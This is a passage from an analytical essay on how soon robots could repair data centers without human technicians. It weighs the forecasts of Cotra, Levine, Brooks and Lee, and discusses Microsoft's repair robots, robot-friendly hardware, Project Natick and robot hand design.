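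Levine is optimistic mainly because of what he calls a flywheel, in which robots that are useful enough for people to pay for collect experience, which makes them better and leads to more sales. He hoped customers would have something useful within one or two years of the interview. When Patel asked why robots wouldn't take as long as self-driving cars, Levine answered that machine perception was much better than when Google began its driving project in 2009, and that robots can often make a mistake, correct it and learn from it, which is too dangerous on a road. Reseating a transceiver partly fits this description, because the link's status shows whether the attempt worked, and the robot can try again if it hasn't damaged a neighboring cable.

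Robot arms are also getting cheaper. Levine's lab at Berkeley bought them for $30,000 each, while Physical Intelligence now pays about $3,000. Cameras and software can correct for a less precise arm, so it doesn't have to be as exact as a traditional factory robot. They can't stop an arm from breaking down, though, and Levine said reliability and cost are the hardware problems he thinks about most. He said robots could in principle help "quite a lot" with building data centers and factories, including factories that make more robots.

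### Predictions from company chiefs

Levine has a financial stake in robotics, and so do the executives who make bolder predictions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2026 that data centers able to replicate themselves with the help of robots were "within grasp" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). When the interviewer asked whether parts and permits were a bigger obstacle than labor, Altman replied that robots could make more of the parts, which would solve the shortage "over a long period of time."

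Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a humanoid robot, predicts that there will be more than a billion humanoids within ten years (Gomez, 2026, *Elon Musk says robots could outnumber humans*). To get there from 10,000 robots a year, manufacturers would have to multiply their output by about 3.5 every year for a decade.

Chiefs of Chinese robot companies have been more cautious:

- Yao Maoqing, a co-founder of AgiBot, expects robots to reach their equivalent of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, in three to five years, according to Ang (2026), in *Humanoids will have their ‘GPT-3.5’ moment within 5 years*.
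- Wang Xingxing of Unitree thinks the "ChatGPT moment" may still be years away, because robots struggle with unfamiliar tasks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots may be years from*, reported the remarks.
- Zhou Jian of UBTech expects humanoids to take over most physical and repetitive work gradually over the next 20 years, according to DIGITIMES's *UBTech CEO says robots will take over most physical jobs* (2026).

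These executives benefit when investors and customers expect rapid progress, so their cautious remarks deserve somewhat more weight than their optimistic ones. But Zhou's estimate of 20 years for most physical work is compatible with good repair robots in ten, since that work includes far more than repair. A "ChatGPT moment" also might not mean that robots can do repairs unattended. ChatGPT became popular while it still made frequent mistakes, and robots could become popular in homes or hotels without being safe to leave alone with a rack of servers.

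### What would lengthen Cotra's forecast

In the debate, Cotra mentioned Google DeepMind videos of general-purpose robots coping with small changes in their surroundings. She expects that technology to improve meaningfully in the next couple of years, and would move her forecast for the robot route later if it stagnated completely.

She also wants to know why robot hands aren't better. If a company could build an excellent hand for $100 million, the remaining problem would be lowering the cost, which often falls as production grows. If nobody could build one at any price, the delay might be much longer. She would like to see graphs of how quickly hands are improving and how quickly companies are making humanoids.

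Cotra would also see progress as slower than she expected if automation failed to spread through power plants, chip factories and the rest of the AI supply chain. The machines wouldn't have to be humanoid. She suggests that researchers list the jobs people still do at each stage, and start by finding out how much physical work TSMC has automated. If her dates are right, robots should take over more of those jobs in the next few years.

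## The view that they are decades away

Rodney Brooks and Timothy B. Lee both expect capable robots to take much longer than Cotra does, but for unrelated reasons. Brooks thinks companies are training robots on the wrong data. Lee thinks that turning even a good prototype into a cheap, durable machine would take many years.

### Brooks's argument about touch

In September 2025, Brooks called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to take over people's manual jobs within decades. He has worked on robots and AI for about 50 years. He co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and a later company of his sold thousands of robots with arms and a torso. He also has a financial interest in this view, since his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors' money.

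Humanoid companies mostly rely on end-to-end learning, which means giving a neural network examples of inputs and correct outputs and letting it work out everything in between. This worked for speech recognition, image labeling and language models. Brooks objects that in all three cases engineers had already prepared the inputs:

- **Speech.** Software cuts the microphone signal into frames of about 25 milliseconds and splits each frame into frequency bands. Much of this method comes from telephone engineers, who had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs.
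- **Images.** The network receives pixels in a grid that keeps neighbors together. Its first layers look for the same patterns everywhere, so it can recognize a cat in any corner of the picture. The design imitates the visual cortex of cats and monkeys.
- **Text.** Writing already breaks language into symbols. Software splits English into roughly 50,000 common words and word fragments, and GPT-3 turned each one into a list of 12,288 numbers before the main network did anything with it.

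People developed recording, photography and writing so that someone else could hear, see or read a thing in another place or at another time. Nobody has done the same for touch. A technician can't record how a connector feels as it clicks into place and play the feeling back to a trainee. Brooks's argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. End-to-end learning succeeded where engineers already had a good way to capture and prepare the signal.
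2. Human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch.
3. There is no good way to capture, store or replay touch.
4. So robots trained without one probably won't become dexterous.

For this reason, Brooks thinks video is the wrong data. He cites press reports that Tesla had workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded shirts. He also cites an announcement by Figure, another humanoid maker, that it would train robots on first-person video of people. Such video shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they press. He considers teleoperation only a little better, because the operator feels very little of what the robot is touching.

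Brooks also thinks the robots are learning the wrong thing. Most training produces a rule that turns the current sensor readings directly into the next movement, whereas people often seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) was confident that both criticisms would hold for at least the next ten years. He was less sure of a third criticism, that learning may be the wrong approach altogether, and wrote that it "may not hold up."

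The first premise only weakly supports the conclusion, because three successes can't show that careful preparation of the signal is necessary. To show that, Brooks would need cases where learning failed because nobody had prepared the signal, and he gives none apart from dexterity, which is the case in dispute. The history he recounts is also partly evidence against the claim. Speech recognition improved when researchers threw out their hand-built models of phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and image labeling improved when they stopped programming computers to look for edges and shapes.

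Even if touch does need something similar, engineers might be able to build it fairly quickly. A Carnegie Mellon thesis, *Brain-Aligned Tactile Representations for Dexterous Robot Learning* (2026), proposes simulated force and torque as a general way to represent touch, based partly on how rodents' whiskers work. So Brooks gives a good reason to expect touch to be harder to learn than speech was, but we can't infer from his argument how long it will take.

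### Cameras as a substitute for touch

In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Collier suggested that a robot might not need a humanlike sense of touch at all. A self-driving car's cameras can't do everything a human eye does, but lidar and radar, which measure distance with lasers and radio waves, make up for some of the difference. Infrared or other sensors might do the same for a robot's hand. When a reader made a similar point under his essay, Brooks answered that he was claiming only that ordinary color cameras alone would not be enough, and wasn't arguing against other sensors.

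That claim was soon tested on fifteen household tasks that Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, had proposed for humanoids. Brooks cited them as examples of what any eight-year-old can do and a humanoid would need to do. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within about three months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Its robots used a key, spread peanut butter and turned a sock inside out, with simple two-fingered grippers and no force sensors. Holson had chosen some of these tasks because he thought they needed force feedback or many-fingered hands. "I was wrong on all those counts," he wrote, as quoted in Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*.

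These were first demonstrations, and Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of only 52%. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of new data, but only because the company started from a model it had already trained on many other robot tasks. A version without that training never succeeded. People collected the new data by steering the robot through each task, so the result doesn't show that a robot can learn these skills from videos of people.

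Holson explained that a wrist camera can detect force indirectly. When the robot presses the knife on the bread, the camera can see the bread squash and the rubber on the robot's fingers bend. This works best with soft things. Suppose the camera can detect a movement of 0.1 mm. If the gripper sits on a soft mount with a stiffness of 2 newtons per millimeter, the camera can detect a change of 0.2 newtons. With a stiff grip of 100 newtons per millimeter, it would miss any change below 10 newtons, which is most of the 12.5 newtons that should be enough to pull out an unlatched transceiver.

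Research on tasks closer to repair gives Brooks more support. *CONTACT* (Saka, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of robots that take things apart, notes that vision-based controllers do well in structured settings but often become less reliable when parts fit tightly or bend. A survey, *Tactile Sensing in Robot Manipulation (2020–2026)*, finds that touch is clearly important for contact-heavy work such as insertion, although industry still rarely uses touch sensing. However, *A computational counterexample to the need for sophisticated tactile sensing* (Mir and Valero-Cuevas, 2025) disputes the assumption that learning to handle objects requires elaborate touch sensors.

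Another reader told Brooks about a law clerk who was born without a sense of touch and manages the basic tasks of daily life. He replied that without touch, nobody can reach into a pocket they can't see into, tell several objects apart and pull out the right one. A repair robot reaching behind a bundle of cables has a similar problem, but unlike a person, it can have a camera in its palm. Figure, one of the two companies Brooks criticized for relying on video, has since added tactile sensing, which its newer controller, Helix 02, uses together with palm cameras. This suggests he was right about the data, but also that companies can change course within months.

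### Brooks's forecast

Brooks wrote in September 2025 that the first profitable use of humanoid robots "with even minimal dexterity" was more than ten years away. He based the number on a rule of thumb from *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics*, not on his argument about touch. Under that rule, a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after the first lab demonstrations before it is cheap and works 99.9% of the time, and each further nine of reliability (99.99%, and so on) takes about another decade. In his view, nobody had yet demonstrated real dexterity in a lab, so the ten years had not begun.

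If we count Physical Intelligence's results as that demonstration, the rule gives the end of 2035 at the earliest. The company's robots would have to cut their failure rate 480-fold, from about 48 in 100 to one in 1,000. After seeing the results, Holson cut his estimate for useful home robots from at least 15 years to at least six, but he warned that the robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock.

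The rule describes projects that human researchers carried out, so the ten years could shrink if AI speeds up robotics as much as Cotra expects.

"More than ten years" also does not have to mean "decades". Brooks predicted in 2018 that dexterous robot hands would become generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hoped, by 2040. He kept those dates in his mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He expects the dexterity of robots in real use to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, but says it may improve markedly before then. A robot that is far worse than a person at most handwork could still swap a transceiver.

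Brooks is optimistic about grippers built for one kind of job. Suction grippers have become much better at picking objects out of jumbled piles, and he thinks specialized designs for small mechanical parts could open up large markets. Microsoft's narrow transceiver gripper is one such design, and his argument gives no reason to doubt that machines like it could soon do supervised repairs. The argument mainly casts doubt on unattended sites that depend on general-purpose humanoids, and on self-sufficient AI, which would need robots for a much wider range of work.

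In a Deccan Herald profile of Brooks, Pras Velagapudi of Agility Robotics, which makes humanoid robots, disagreed that general-purpose robots need human-level dexterity to be valuable.

### Lee's argument from practice

Lee's argument would apply even if somebody built an excellent hand tomorrow. In the debate, he estimated that it would take another 10 to 20 years to go from the first prototype of a robot with all the relevant human abilities to 100 million or a billion machines that are cheap and easy to repair. He described a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades.

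He bases this on machines he has covered as a journalist. About six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see the delivery robots made by Starship. Each one was a box on wheels that carried lunch along the sidewalk at four miles an hour. They worked well, and Lee wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship is now far bigger, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, because the hardware needed no breakthrough. He suspects a combination of thin profits, the human labor the robots still need and the engineering needed to make them reliable and easy to fix. Brooks counts at least three people in every robot food delivery: one to load the robot, the customer who unloads it and a remote operator who can take over.

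Waymo, Google's sister company for driverless taxis, is more of a software case. Lee said that ten years ago its cars handled about 99% of situations correctly, and that it proved very hard to predict when they would reach 99.99%. Brooks writes in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that he first saw a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987, and rode in a predecessor of Waymo's taxis in 2012. Waymo's service reached five major US cities in 2025, and the company planned to reach ten in 2026.

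Waymo's driverless cars still depend on people. Remote staff provide guidance when the software requests it, and gig workers earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software can treat a dark light as a stop sign, but it sometimes requests confirmation from a person. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and stationary cars blocked intersections. The same could happen at an unattended site maintained by robots. A cooling failure might cause dozens of unfamiliar faults in an hour, and the robots would need more help just as the remote staff became too busy to provide it.

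These are only two cases, and both machines work in public, where pedestrians, weather and city officials slow progress. A data center is private and indoors, and its owner loses money whenever a large AI cluster stops. Some complex technologies have also spread faster than sceptics expected. Launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew about 38% a year for eight years, a pace Brooks admits he did not foresee.

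That growth rate can roughly check Lee's 10 to 20 years. The table again starts from 10,000 good robots in the first year and compares Cotra's hypothetical yearly doubling with 38% yearly growth. It does not subtract robots that wear out.

| Total robots built | Output doubles every year | Output grows 38% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 7 years | 11 years |
| 10 million | 10 years | 18 years |
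| 100 million | 13 years | 26 years |
| 1 billion | 17 years | 33 years |

Yearly doubling would therefore produce 100 million to a billion robots in about the time Lee estimates, but growth at Falcon 9's pace would take longer. Cotra thinks millions of robots could be enough, though, and repairing data centers would take far fewer.

Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. Cotra, by contrast, puts the chance within ten years above 50%.

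The wait after a prototype explains only part of Lee's median. If a suitable prototype appeared today, his rule would give 2036 to 2046, at least 30 years before his median. Part of that gap is the time until the prototype exists, which he doesn't estimate. He also suspects that steel and plastic may never match some abilities of the human body. A robot's finger doesn't heal when something cuts it, for example. Similarly, airplanes outperform birds in some respects, but nobody knows how to build a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch.

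None of this makes supervised repair unlikely in the next few years. An expensive robot that breaks down every week can still be useful if a technician is there to fix it. Lee expects people and robots to work side by side for a long time.

### Tacit knowledge

Lee also doubts that AI systems would know enough to keep their own supply chain running. He asked Cotra to imagine that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing.

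Technicians sometimes pull a transceiver out by its cable. An AI that had only read the manuals wouldn't know that they do this, or when they can do it without causing damage.

Cotra answered that companies would already have trained AI on this knowledge, because automating what the Taiwanese workers do would be profitable. She also said AI might become so good at learning that it could work out whatever was missing by reading textbooks and running efficient experiments.

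Her first answer makes Lee's example, in which the experts disappear overnight, much less persuasive. She expects companies to automate physical and intellectual work in parallel, so the experts would still be there to demonstrate their jobs and correct mistakes. Lee accepted that some AI might by then have all the information the others needed. Her answer is less convincing for a small supplier of an obscure part, where few people have the knowledge and nobody earns much by recording it. Her second answer covers those cases too, but it depends on how long the experiments take, since an AI can't learn within a week which repair will prevent a fault that takes a year to appear.

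This dispute matters most for self-sufficient AI. An unattended data center could still get advice by phone from the company that made its switches. But Lee suspects that factories have already automated most routine work and still need people partly to fix machines that break. If so, repair could be among the last jobs in a chip factory to be automated.

### The last 1% of tasks

Lee thinks that for many jobs, a robot could do 99% of the work but a person would have to be there for the rest. His examples include climbing telephone poles to replace fiber-optic cable and moving through crawl spaces to connect it. The people who do such jobs can't all live in one place. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, for example, someone has to be there.

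Suppose a company runs 500 data centers with ten technicians each, and robots take over 99% of the work. The remaining work would keep only 50 of the 5,000 technicians busy. But if every site needs a technician within reach, the company still has to employ 500. That is 90% fewer technicians, but none of the sites is unattended. If the company then expands to 5,000 data centers, it needs 5,000 technicians again.

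Cotra asked whether an AI civilization with millions of robot bodies might need only thousands of people. Lee said no, and guessed that it could need millions or even hundreds of millions. Cotra replied that within ten years, robots may have trained on many of the rare tasks or be able to learn them on the job, so an unfamiliar task would slow the system down without stopping it.

Her reply seems right for jobs that a robot can safely practice and physically do. But better learning can't help with a job that the robot's body doesn't allow. Physical Intelligence's robot couldn't turn a dress shirt the right way out and hang it up because its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve, a problem that only a different gripper or a different shirt would fix.

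Lee thinks changing the objects that robots handle could help a lot. If cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands became common, he said, they could probably do most tasks, though people might have to redesign the world's machines "to have bigger knobs or something."

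## The view that hardware should be redesigned for simpler robots

Lee mentioned bigger knobs only in passing, but Hong and colleagues at Microsoft take a similar idea much further. They argue that data centers should use small machines built for particular jobs instead of robots with humanlike hands, and hardware that those machines can easily grip and plug in. If they are right, the date of the first unattended site depends on both what companies buy and how quickly robots become dexterous.

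### Microsoft's plan for self-maintaining data centers

Hong and colleagues "simply do not believe" that a humanoid body or a handlike gripper suits most data center work. Lifting heavy equipment out of a rack at head height is hard even for a skilled person. A small robot could sit inside a rack or slide along the front of a row. The group has also found that reusing common parts makes small robots easier to repair and keeps the cost of each below that of a large one. A site would need several small robots, though, and the group doesn't compare the cost of a full set with that of one large robot.

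The four stages of automation in the Microsoft plan are easiest to follow through one job, such as cleaning a fiber:

- **Level 1, operator assistance.** A technician unplugs the transceiver with its cable attached and puts both into a cleaning robot. The robot separates them, cleans and inspects each one, and joins them again.
- **Level 2, partial automation.** A second robot unplugs the transceiver and hands it to the cleaner. A person supervises or steers.
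- **Level 3, high automation.** The two robots do the whole job, from unplugging to plugging back in, with limited supervision.
- **Level 4, full automation.** Robots do every repair in the building, including jobs that these two can't do, such as laying a new fiber. Designers could then pack the racks more densely than human technicians could tolerate.

Hong and colleagues don't explain why Levels 3 and 4 should be easier to reach after Level 2, and Level 4 may well be the hardest step. Engineers can choose which jobs to automate up to Level 3, but Level 4 includes all the rare and awkward ones. This fits the group's judgment that a fully self-maintaining data center is many years away.

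The plan also puts cloud software in charge of the robots. Instead of filing a ticket and waiting for a technician, the software would schedule the repair itself:

1. The software detects a bad link and chooses a time for the repair.
2. The robot reports which cables it will have to touch.
3. The software moves traffic off those cables.
4. The robot does the repair and reports any contact with other cables.
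5. The software checks the links and restores the traffic.

It could also order preventive work. For example, if reseating has fixed several links on one switch, a robot could reseat the rest during a quiet period. Operators do little of this now because it takes technicians' time and they sometimes break things.

Hong and colleagues think repairs could take minutes instead of hours or days. If a site has 100,000 links and each fails once every five years on average, about 55 fail every day. If each repair takes two days, about 110 links are down at any moment. If each takes ten minutes, fewer than one is down on average, and the site needs far fewer spares.

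### How well the transceiver robot works

That example assumes every repair succeeds. Microsoft's robot for reseating transceivers succeeded in 25 of 30 real attempts, and the way it works shows where hardware that is easier to handle would help.

The robot uses a 3D model of the switch to work out where the ports are, and its cameras locate the switch by the square markers printed on it. Sarantopoulos and colleagues taught the robot to recognize pull tabs using 10,000 computer-generated images of bent and twisted tabs, because data centers restrict access and real photographs are hard to collect. Other software first cuts the tab out of the picture, and the cut-out shapes look much the same in real and artificial images.

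The robot takes a few minutes to build a detailed map of the cables, using photographs from more than 50 positions. For a quick look at one port, it takes six photographs from three positions and builds a rougher map within seconds.

After the gripper pushes the neighboring cables down out of the way, it moves in a straight line to a point below the transceiver and grips the transceiver without squeezing the fiber or its connector.

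The planner succeeded in 92.6% of 1,000 simulated scenes, but this figure covers only the approach, while the 83.3% from the real trials covers the whole job. With 30 real trials, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 66% to 93%. Sarantopoulos and colleagues write that the robot generally did not harm nearby cables, but they don't report whether the neighboring links lost data when the robot moved those cables.

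The trials used a single row of cables with some free space between them. The robot has trouble with black tabs in dark surroundings and can handle only upright tabs. The researchers suggest better lighting, a rotating mount and a new gripper. A switch maker could solve some of the same problems more simply by using brightly colored tabs that all face the same way.

In 2024 the group wasn't working on replacing fibers, but Microsoft Research's *Future AI Infrastructure* page now lists fiber installation among the robots' tasks. The page gives no success rates.

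### Connectors, latches and labels for robots

A blind-mate connector joins two halves as a part slides into place, so nobody has to see or reach the connection. Supermicro (2024), a server maker, notes that such connectors align themselves and tolerate small errors. If guides allowed a 2 mm error in each direction, a robot with a typical sideways error of 0.7 mm would start within tolerance about 99% of the time, compared with 76% of the time using Molex's Mirror Mezz connector.

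The Japanese telecoms company SoftBank has designed a "robot-friendly" rack (SoftBank, 2025). Metal bars at the back supply power, a blind-mate connector carries cooling water, and an optical connector carries data. SoftBank says a robot only has to push a server into the rack to install or replace it. The company planned to test the rack with robots in real conditions. An earlier US patent, *Automated data center* (Adrian, 2020), describes a similar design in which servers slide into a grid of slots and connect at the back.

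Latches can replace screws, which a robot would have to find, turn and avoid dropping. Robotics 24/7's *Southco launches RA Rack Attach latching component for servers* describes a latch that is 7 mm thick and supports 50 kg. A lever can also reduce the force a robot needs to apply. If the handle moves ten times as far as the connector, a connector that takes 260 newtons needs only about 26 newtons at the handle, ignoring friction.

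Some of these changes were originally meant to help people doing repairs. The Open Compute Project's *Open Rack Design Guide v1.0*, an early standard for shared server designs, called for routine service without tools and for faults that technicians could identify from the front of the rack.

A robot can use machine-readable labels to identify a part and locate it exactly, which would help it choose the right module and reach it. Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (2026) also lists good lighting, enough clearance and consistent rack dimensions among the preparations a site needs.

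Microsoft designed the whole storage system in Project Silica with robots in mind. The system stores data in pieces of glass, and small robots carry the glass between the shelves and the machines that read and write it, according to Microsoft's *CRAFT*. These robots don't have to push through loose cables or recognize dozens of pull tabs.

### NVIDIA's trays with almost no cables

The best before-and-after numbers come from NVIDIA's Vera Rubin computing tray, a flat unit of AI chips that slides into a rack. Andrew Bell, a senior hardware executive at NVIDIA, gave these in Fast Company's *Where Nvidia is going, it doesn’t need cables*:

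| | Previous tray | Vera Rubin tray |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cables | 50 or 60 | 2 |
| Assembly time | 2 to 3 hours | 5 minutes |
| Correct on the first try | about 20% in early production | 95% |

StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* gives a shorter time for the old tray, about 100 minutes. It reports that assembly and servicing are now 18 times faster, which also puts the new time at between five and six minutes.

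Having fewer cables could explain most of the improvement in first-try success. If cables cause all the mistakes and workers connect each one correctly 97.1% of the time, the chance of getting all 55 right is 0.971 to the power of 55, or about 20%. With two cables, the same workers would succeed about 94% of the time, close to NVIDIA's 95%. Similarly, a robot that makes a mistake on 3% of connections would connect every cable correctly on about 19% of the old trays and 94% of the new ones.

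These numbers mostly describe people assembling new trays in factories, rather than robots replacing broken ones in a live rack. StorageReview also lists two coolant hoses that still connect from outside, which bend much as cables do. But NVIDIA had its own reasons to make the change, since every new factory team had to learn how to wire the old tray. Data centers may therefore get hardware that suits robots even if their owners never plan to use any.

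The redesign depended on NVIDIA replacing the fans with liquid cooling, which freed space for a large internal connector. That connector would have blocked the airflow in an air-cooled tray. Removing cables from older designs may therefore require new cooling.

### Parts that need less repair

Designers can also remove the need for a repair. Ordinary fiber connectors press two polished ends together, so a speck of dust between them can block the light. StorageReview's *Azure Becomes First Announced Hyperscaler to Deploy 3M’s Expanded Beam Optical Fiber* describes connectors that use lenses to widen the beam and send it across an air gap. A beam ten times as wide has a hundred times the area, so a particle large enough to cover the original beam would block only about 1% of the light.

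3M (2026), which makes these connectors, announced in July that Microsoft would install them in its Azure data centers and that Microsoft expected to clean and inspect fibers less often. Microsoft built its cleaning robot for that work, so the connectors may leave the robot with less to do. The announcement doesn't include failure rates.

Microsoft is also developing cables that send data with microLEDs, tiny lights that tolerate heat and dust better than lasers. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft expects to commercialize MicroLED datacenter cables by late 2027* reports that the cables fail up to 100 times less often than conventional optical links. At best, the imaginary site with 55 link failures a day would have about one every two days. The cables reach only 50 meters, so they can't replace every fiber.

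### Fail in place and Project Natick

"Fail in place" means leaving broken parts where they are and relying on spares already installed, so it needs no repair robot. Microsoft tried this in Project Natick, an experimental data center on the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands.

The data center was a sealed steel cylinder 12.2 meters long and 2.8 meters across. It held 12 racks of standard servers in dry nitrogen at normal pressure. Microsoft planned for it to run for up to five years without maintenance, about as long as the company expected the computers to last. A crew lowered it in June 2018 and brought it back up in July 2020.

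Six of 855 undersea servers failed in just over 25 months, according to DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more*. (Microsoft's project page counts 864 servers.) In the comparison group, eight of 135 servers in an ordinary data center on land failed. Microsoft's widely repeated figure of one-eighth comes from these failure rates of 0.7% and 5.9%.

Chance is very unlikely to explain such a large difference. But the ratio is imprecise because there were only 14 failures in total, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 3 to 24.

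The reason for the difference is also uncertain. Microsoft mainly credits the nitrogen, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and the absence of people who might bump the equipment. DCD also credits the steady temperature. All three differed between sea and land, so the comparison can't separate their effects. If nitrogen accounted for most of the difference, an operator could fill a sealed hall on land with it and use robots, which don't need to breathe, for repairs. If people bumping the equipment caused most of the failures on land, the robots would have to be gentler than technicians.

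At a constant failure rate, Natick would have lost about 1.7% of its servers in five years. Even at the failure rate on land, it would have lost about 14%. An operator could make up for that by installing roughly 16% more servers at the start.

In 2024 Noelle Walsh, who ran Microsoft's cloud operations, told DCD that the company's undersea project had worked but that she wasn't building subsea data centers "anywhere in the world." Experts interviewed for ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial* thought the idea had never been truly feasible for businesses. The Chinese company Highlander deployed a commercial undersea data center off Hainan in 2023.

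DCD also asked Walsh whether Natick might lead to data centers with robots and no people. She replied that Microsoft was looking at robots more for moving very heavy servers, and that "we need people." Her plans were much more modest than the research group's.

### Old equipment, spares and unexpected faults

One objection to redesign is that data centers are full of equipment not designed for robots. Data Center Frontier considers automated part swaps more feasible in purpose-built racks and far harder in old or mixed ones. Its four-phase forecast puts basic handling work two to four years away and facilities designed for robots last.

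Some researchers would rather improve the robots than redesign the hardware. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026) describes tests modeled on today's crowded switches, where human intervention is still common, and reports attempts at them using learned controllers. Companies also want to automate their existing sites. Meta, for example, is testing robots for power cycling and network connections at several of its campuses, according to TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*.

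Supporters of redesign reply that computers don't stay in service for long. If computers last five years and every new one from 2028 suits robots, most of the old ones will be gone by 2033. Adapters could help in the meantime, and SoftBank has designed some that fit general-purpose servers into its rack. Microsoft's microLED prototype has the shape of a standard transceiver and needs no changes to the server or switch. Buildings and cable routes last much longer, though, so a robot-friendly server may be installed in a hall where robots have trouble working.

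Manufacturers would also have to agree on designs. They already follow a standard for the electrical end of a transceiver, but not for the end that a robot has to grip. Large cloud companies may be able to make them agree on one. Bill Beck, an executive at the toolmaker Stanley Black & Decker, told Data Center Frontier that these companies account for nearly 80% of data center demand. In a step toward shared connector designs, 3M's *New coalition launches to advance and scale optical connections* (2026) announced a group of companies that will write open specifications for expanded-beam connectors.

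The cost of spares counts more against leaving failed hardware in place than against robotic repair. Natick's approach suits servers that work independently, because losing one loses only that server's computing power. In an AI cluster, one broken link can idle many chips, but a spare for every link would cost too much. Hong and colleagues propose faster repairs so that fewer spares are needed.

How much this helps depends on the robot's success rate. At the site with 55 failed links a day, a robot that succeeds 83.3% of the time would leave about nine a day for technicians, assuming reseating could fix all of them. If those nine still wait two days each, about 18 links would be down at any moment instead of 110. Nearly all the remaining downtime would come from the robot's failures, so making the robot faster would barely help.

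Unexpected faults are harder to handle. A robot that slides trays in and out may be unable to straighten a bent pin, free a jammed latch or stop a coolant leak. If the fault is inside the tray, the robot can replace the whole tray and send the faulty one to a workshop, where a person or a more capable robot has room to repair it. This takes some working parts out of service along with the broken one, but it lets the robot handle many different faults with the same simple movement.

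If the damage is on the rack's side of the connector, a new tray won't help. The operator can leave that slot empty and use a spare slot, which is the fail-in-place approach again. That doesn't work for a leaking pipe that cools the whole row. The site would need either a duplicate pipe with valves to isolate the leak, or someone who can come and fix it.

Lee's point about the last 1% of tasks therefore still applies. Redesign can reduce the number of repairs that need dexterity, but a site with even a few such repairs a year needs a technician within reach or a much more versatile robot. Redesign could also make those repairs harder for technicians, who can't easily or safely work in a hall that is packed too tightly for people or filled with nitrogen.

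Redesign is most useful where one buyer controls both the equipment and the building, as large cloud companies often do. Engineers can also design spacecraft so that robots can service them. Self-sufficient AI would need the same changes in chip factories, power plants and mines. These use a wide variety of machines from many suppliers, and much of that equipment stays in use far longer than a server.

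## Whether the hand or the software is the limit

If today's arms and hands are good enough for repair work, better control software could make existing robots useful almost at once, which would favor Cotra's dates. If they aren't, companies will first have to design better hands and sensors, test them for wear and build them in quantity. That would favor Lee's dates, although the delay could still be much shorter than decades.

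Whether the hand or the software is the limit depends on the job. An ordinary two-fingered gripper has one degree of freedom, opening and closing. *Robot Hands Are Getting Better*, a 2026 overview from the newsletter It Can Think, considers this enough for a very wide range of tasks, but notes that nobody sees demonstrations of the tasks that fail. Turning an object within the hand, holding something long and thin, and using tools made for people tend to need more fingers. Reseating a transceiver doesn't involve any of these, and a slim gripper fits between the cables better than a hand. But a robot that has to do everything a technician does will also need to handle screwdrivers and loose cables.

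### Motors, gears and tendons

A human hand has about 21 or 22 degrees of freedom, depending on how one counts. A robot hand that copies them needs many motors in a small space, and small motors are weak.

Gears can make up for the low torque, or turning force, of a motor small enough to fit inside a finger. A finger 8 cm long that presses with 10 newtons at its tip needs a torque of 0.8 newton-meters at its base joint. If the motor produces 0.008 newton-meters, a gear ratio of 100 to 1 would supply the required torque, ignoring friction, but the joint would turn 100 times more slowly than the motor.

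However, the gears make the finger hard to push back. They multiply the motor's inertia, its resistance to changes in speed, by the square of the gear ratio, which is 10,000 for the 100-to-1 ratio here. With plausible values for the finger and motor, this raises the fingertip's effective mass when it hits a table from 17 grams to about 170 grams. Hands often bump into things, and the gear teeth have to withstand each impact.

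Gears also keep small forces from reaching the motor. If it takes 0.1 newton-meters to turn them backward, a push of less than about 1.25 newtons at the fingertip won't register at the motor. A hand with high gear ratios therefore needs separate sensors to detect light contact.

Walking robots have an easier solution. MIT's Mini Cheetah, a four-legged robot, uses larger motors with low gear ratios, so its legs yield when pushed. Motors strong enough to do this don't normally fit in a hand. The robot-hand makers Sharpa and Wuji instead build very small motors into the joints, use high gear ratios and rely on software to make the fingers yield.

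The main alternative is to move the motors out of the fingers and pull on the joints with cables called tendons. Much of the muscle that moves human fingers is in the forearm, and 1X Technologies, a Californian company, put the hand motors of its humanoid Neo there too. According to Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"*, the hand has 25 joints, and Tesla has also moved the motors of its Optimus hand to the forearm. 1X says Neo can pick up single screws, use a screwdriver and plug in a USB-C charger, but it gives no success rates.

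Tendons keep the fingers slim and light, but they rub wherever they bend around something. The tension that gets through is

tension at the finger = tension at the motor × e^(−µθ),

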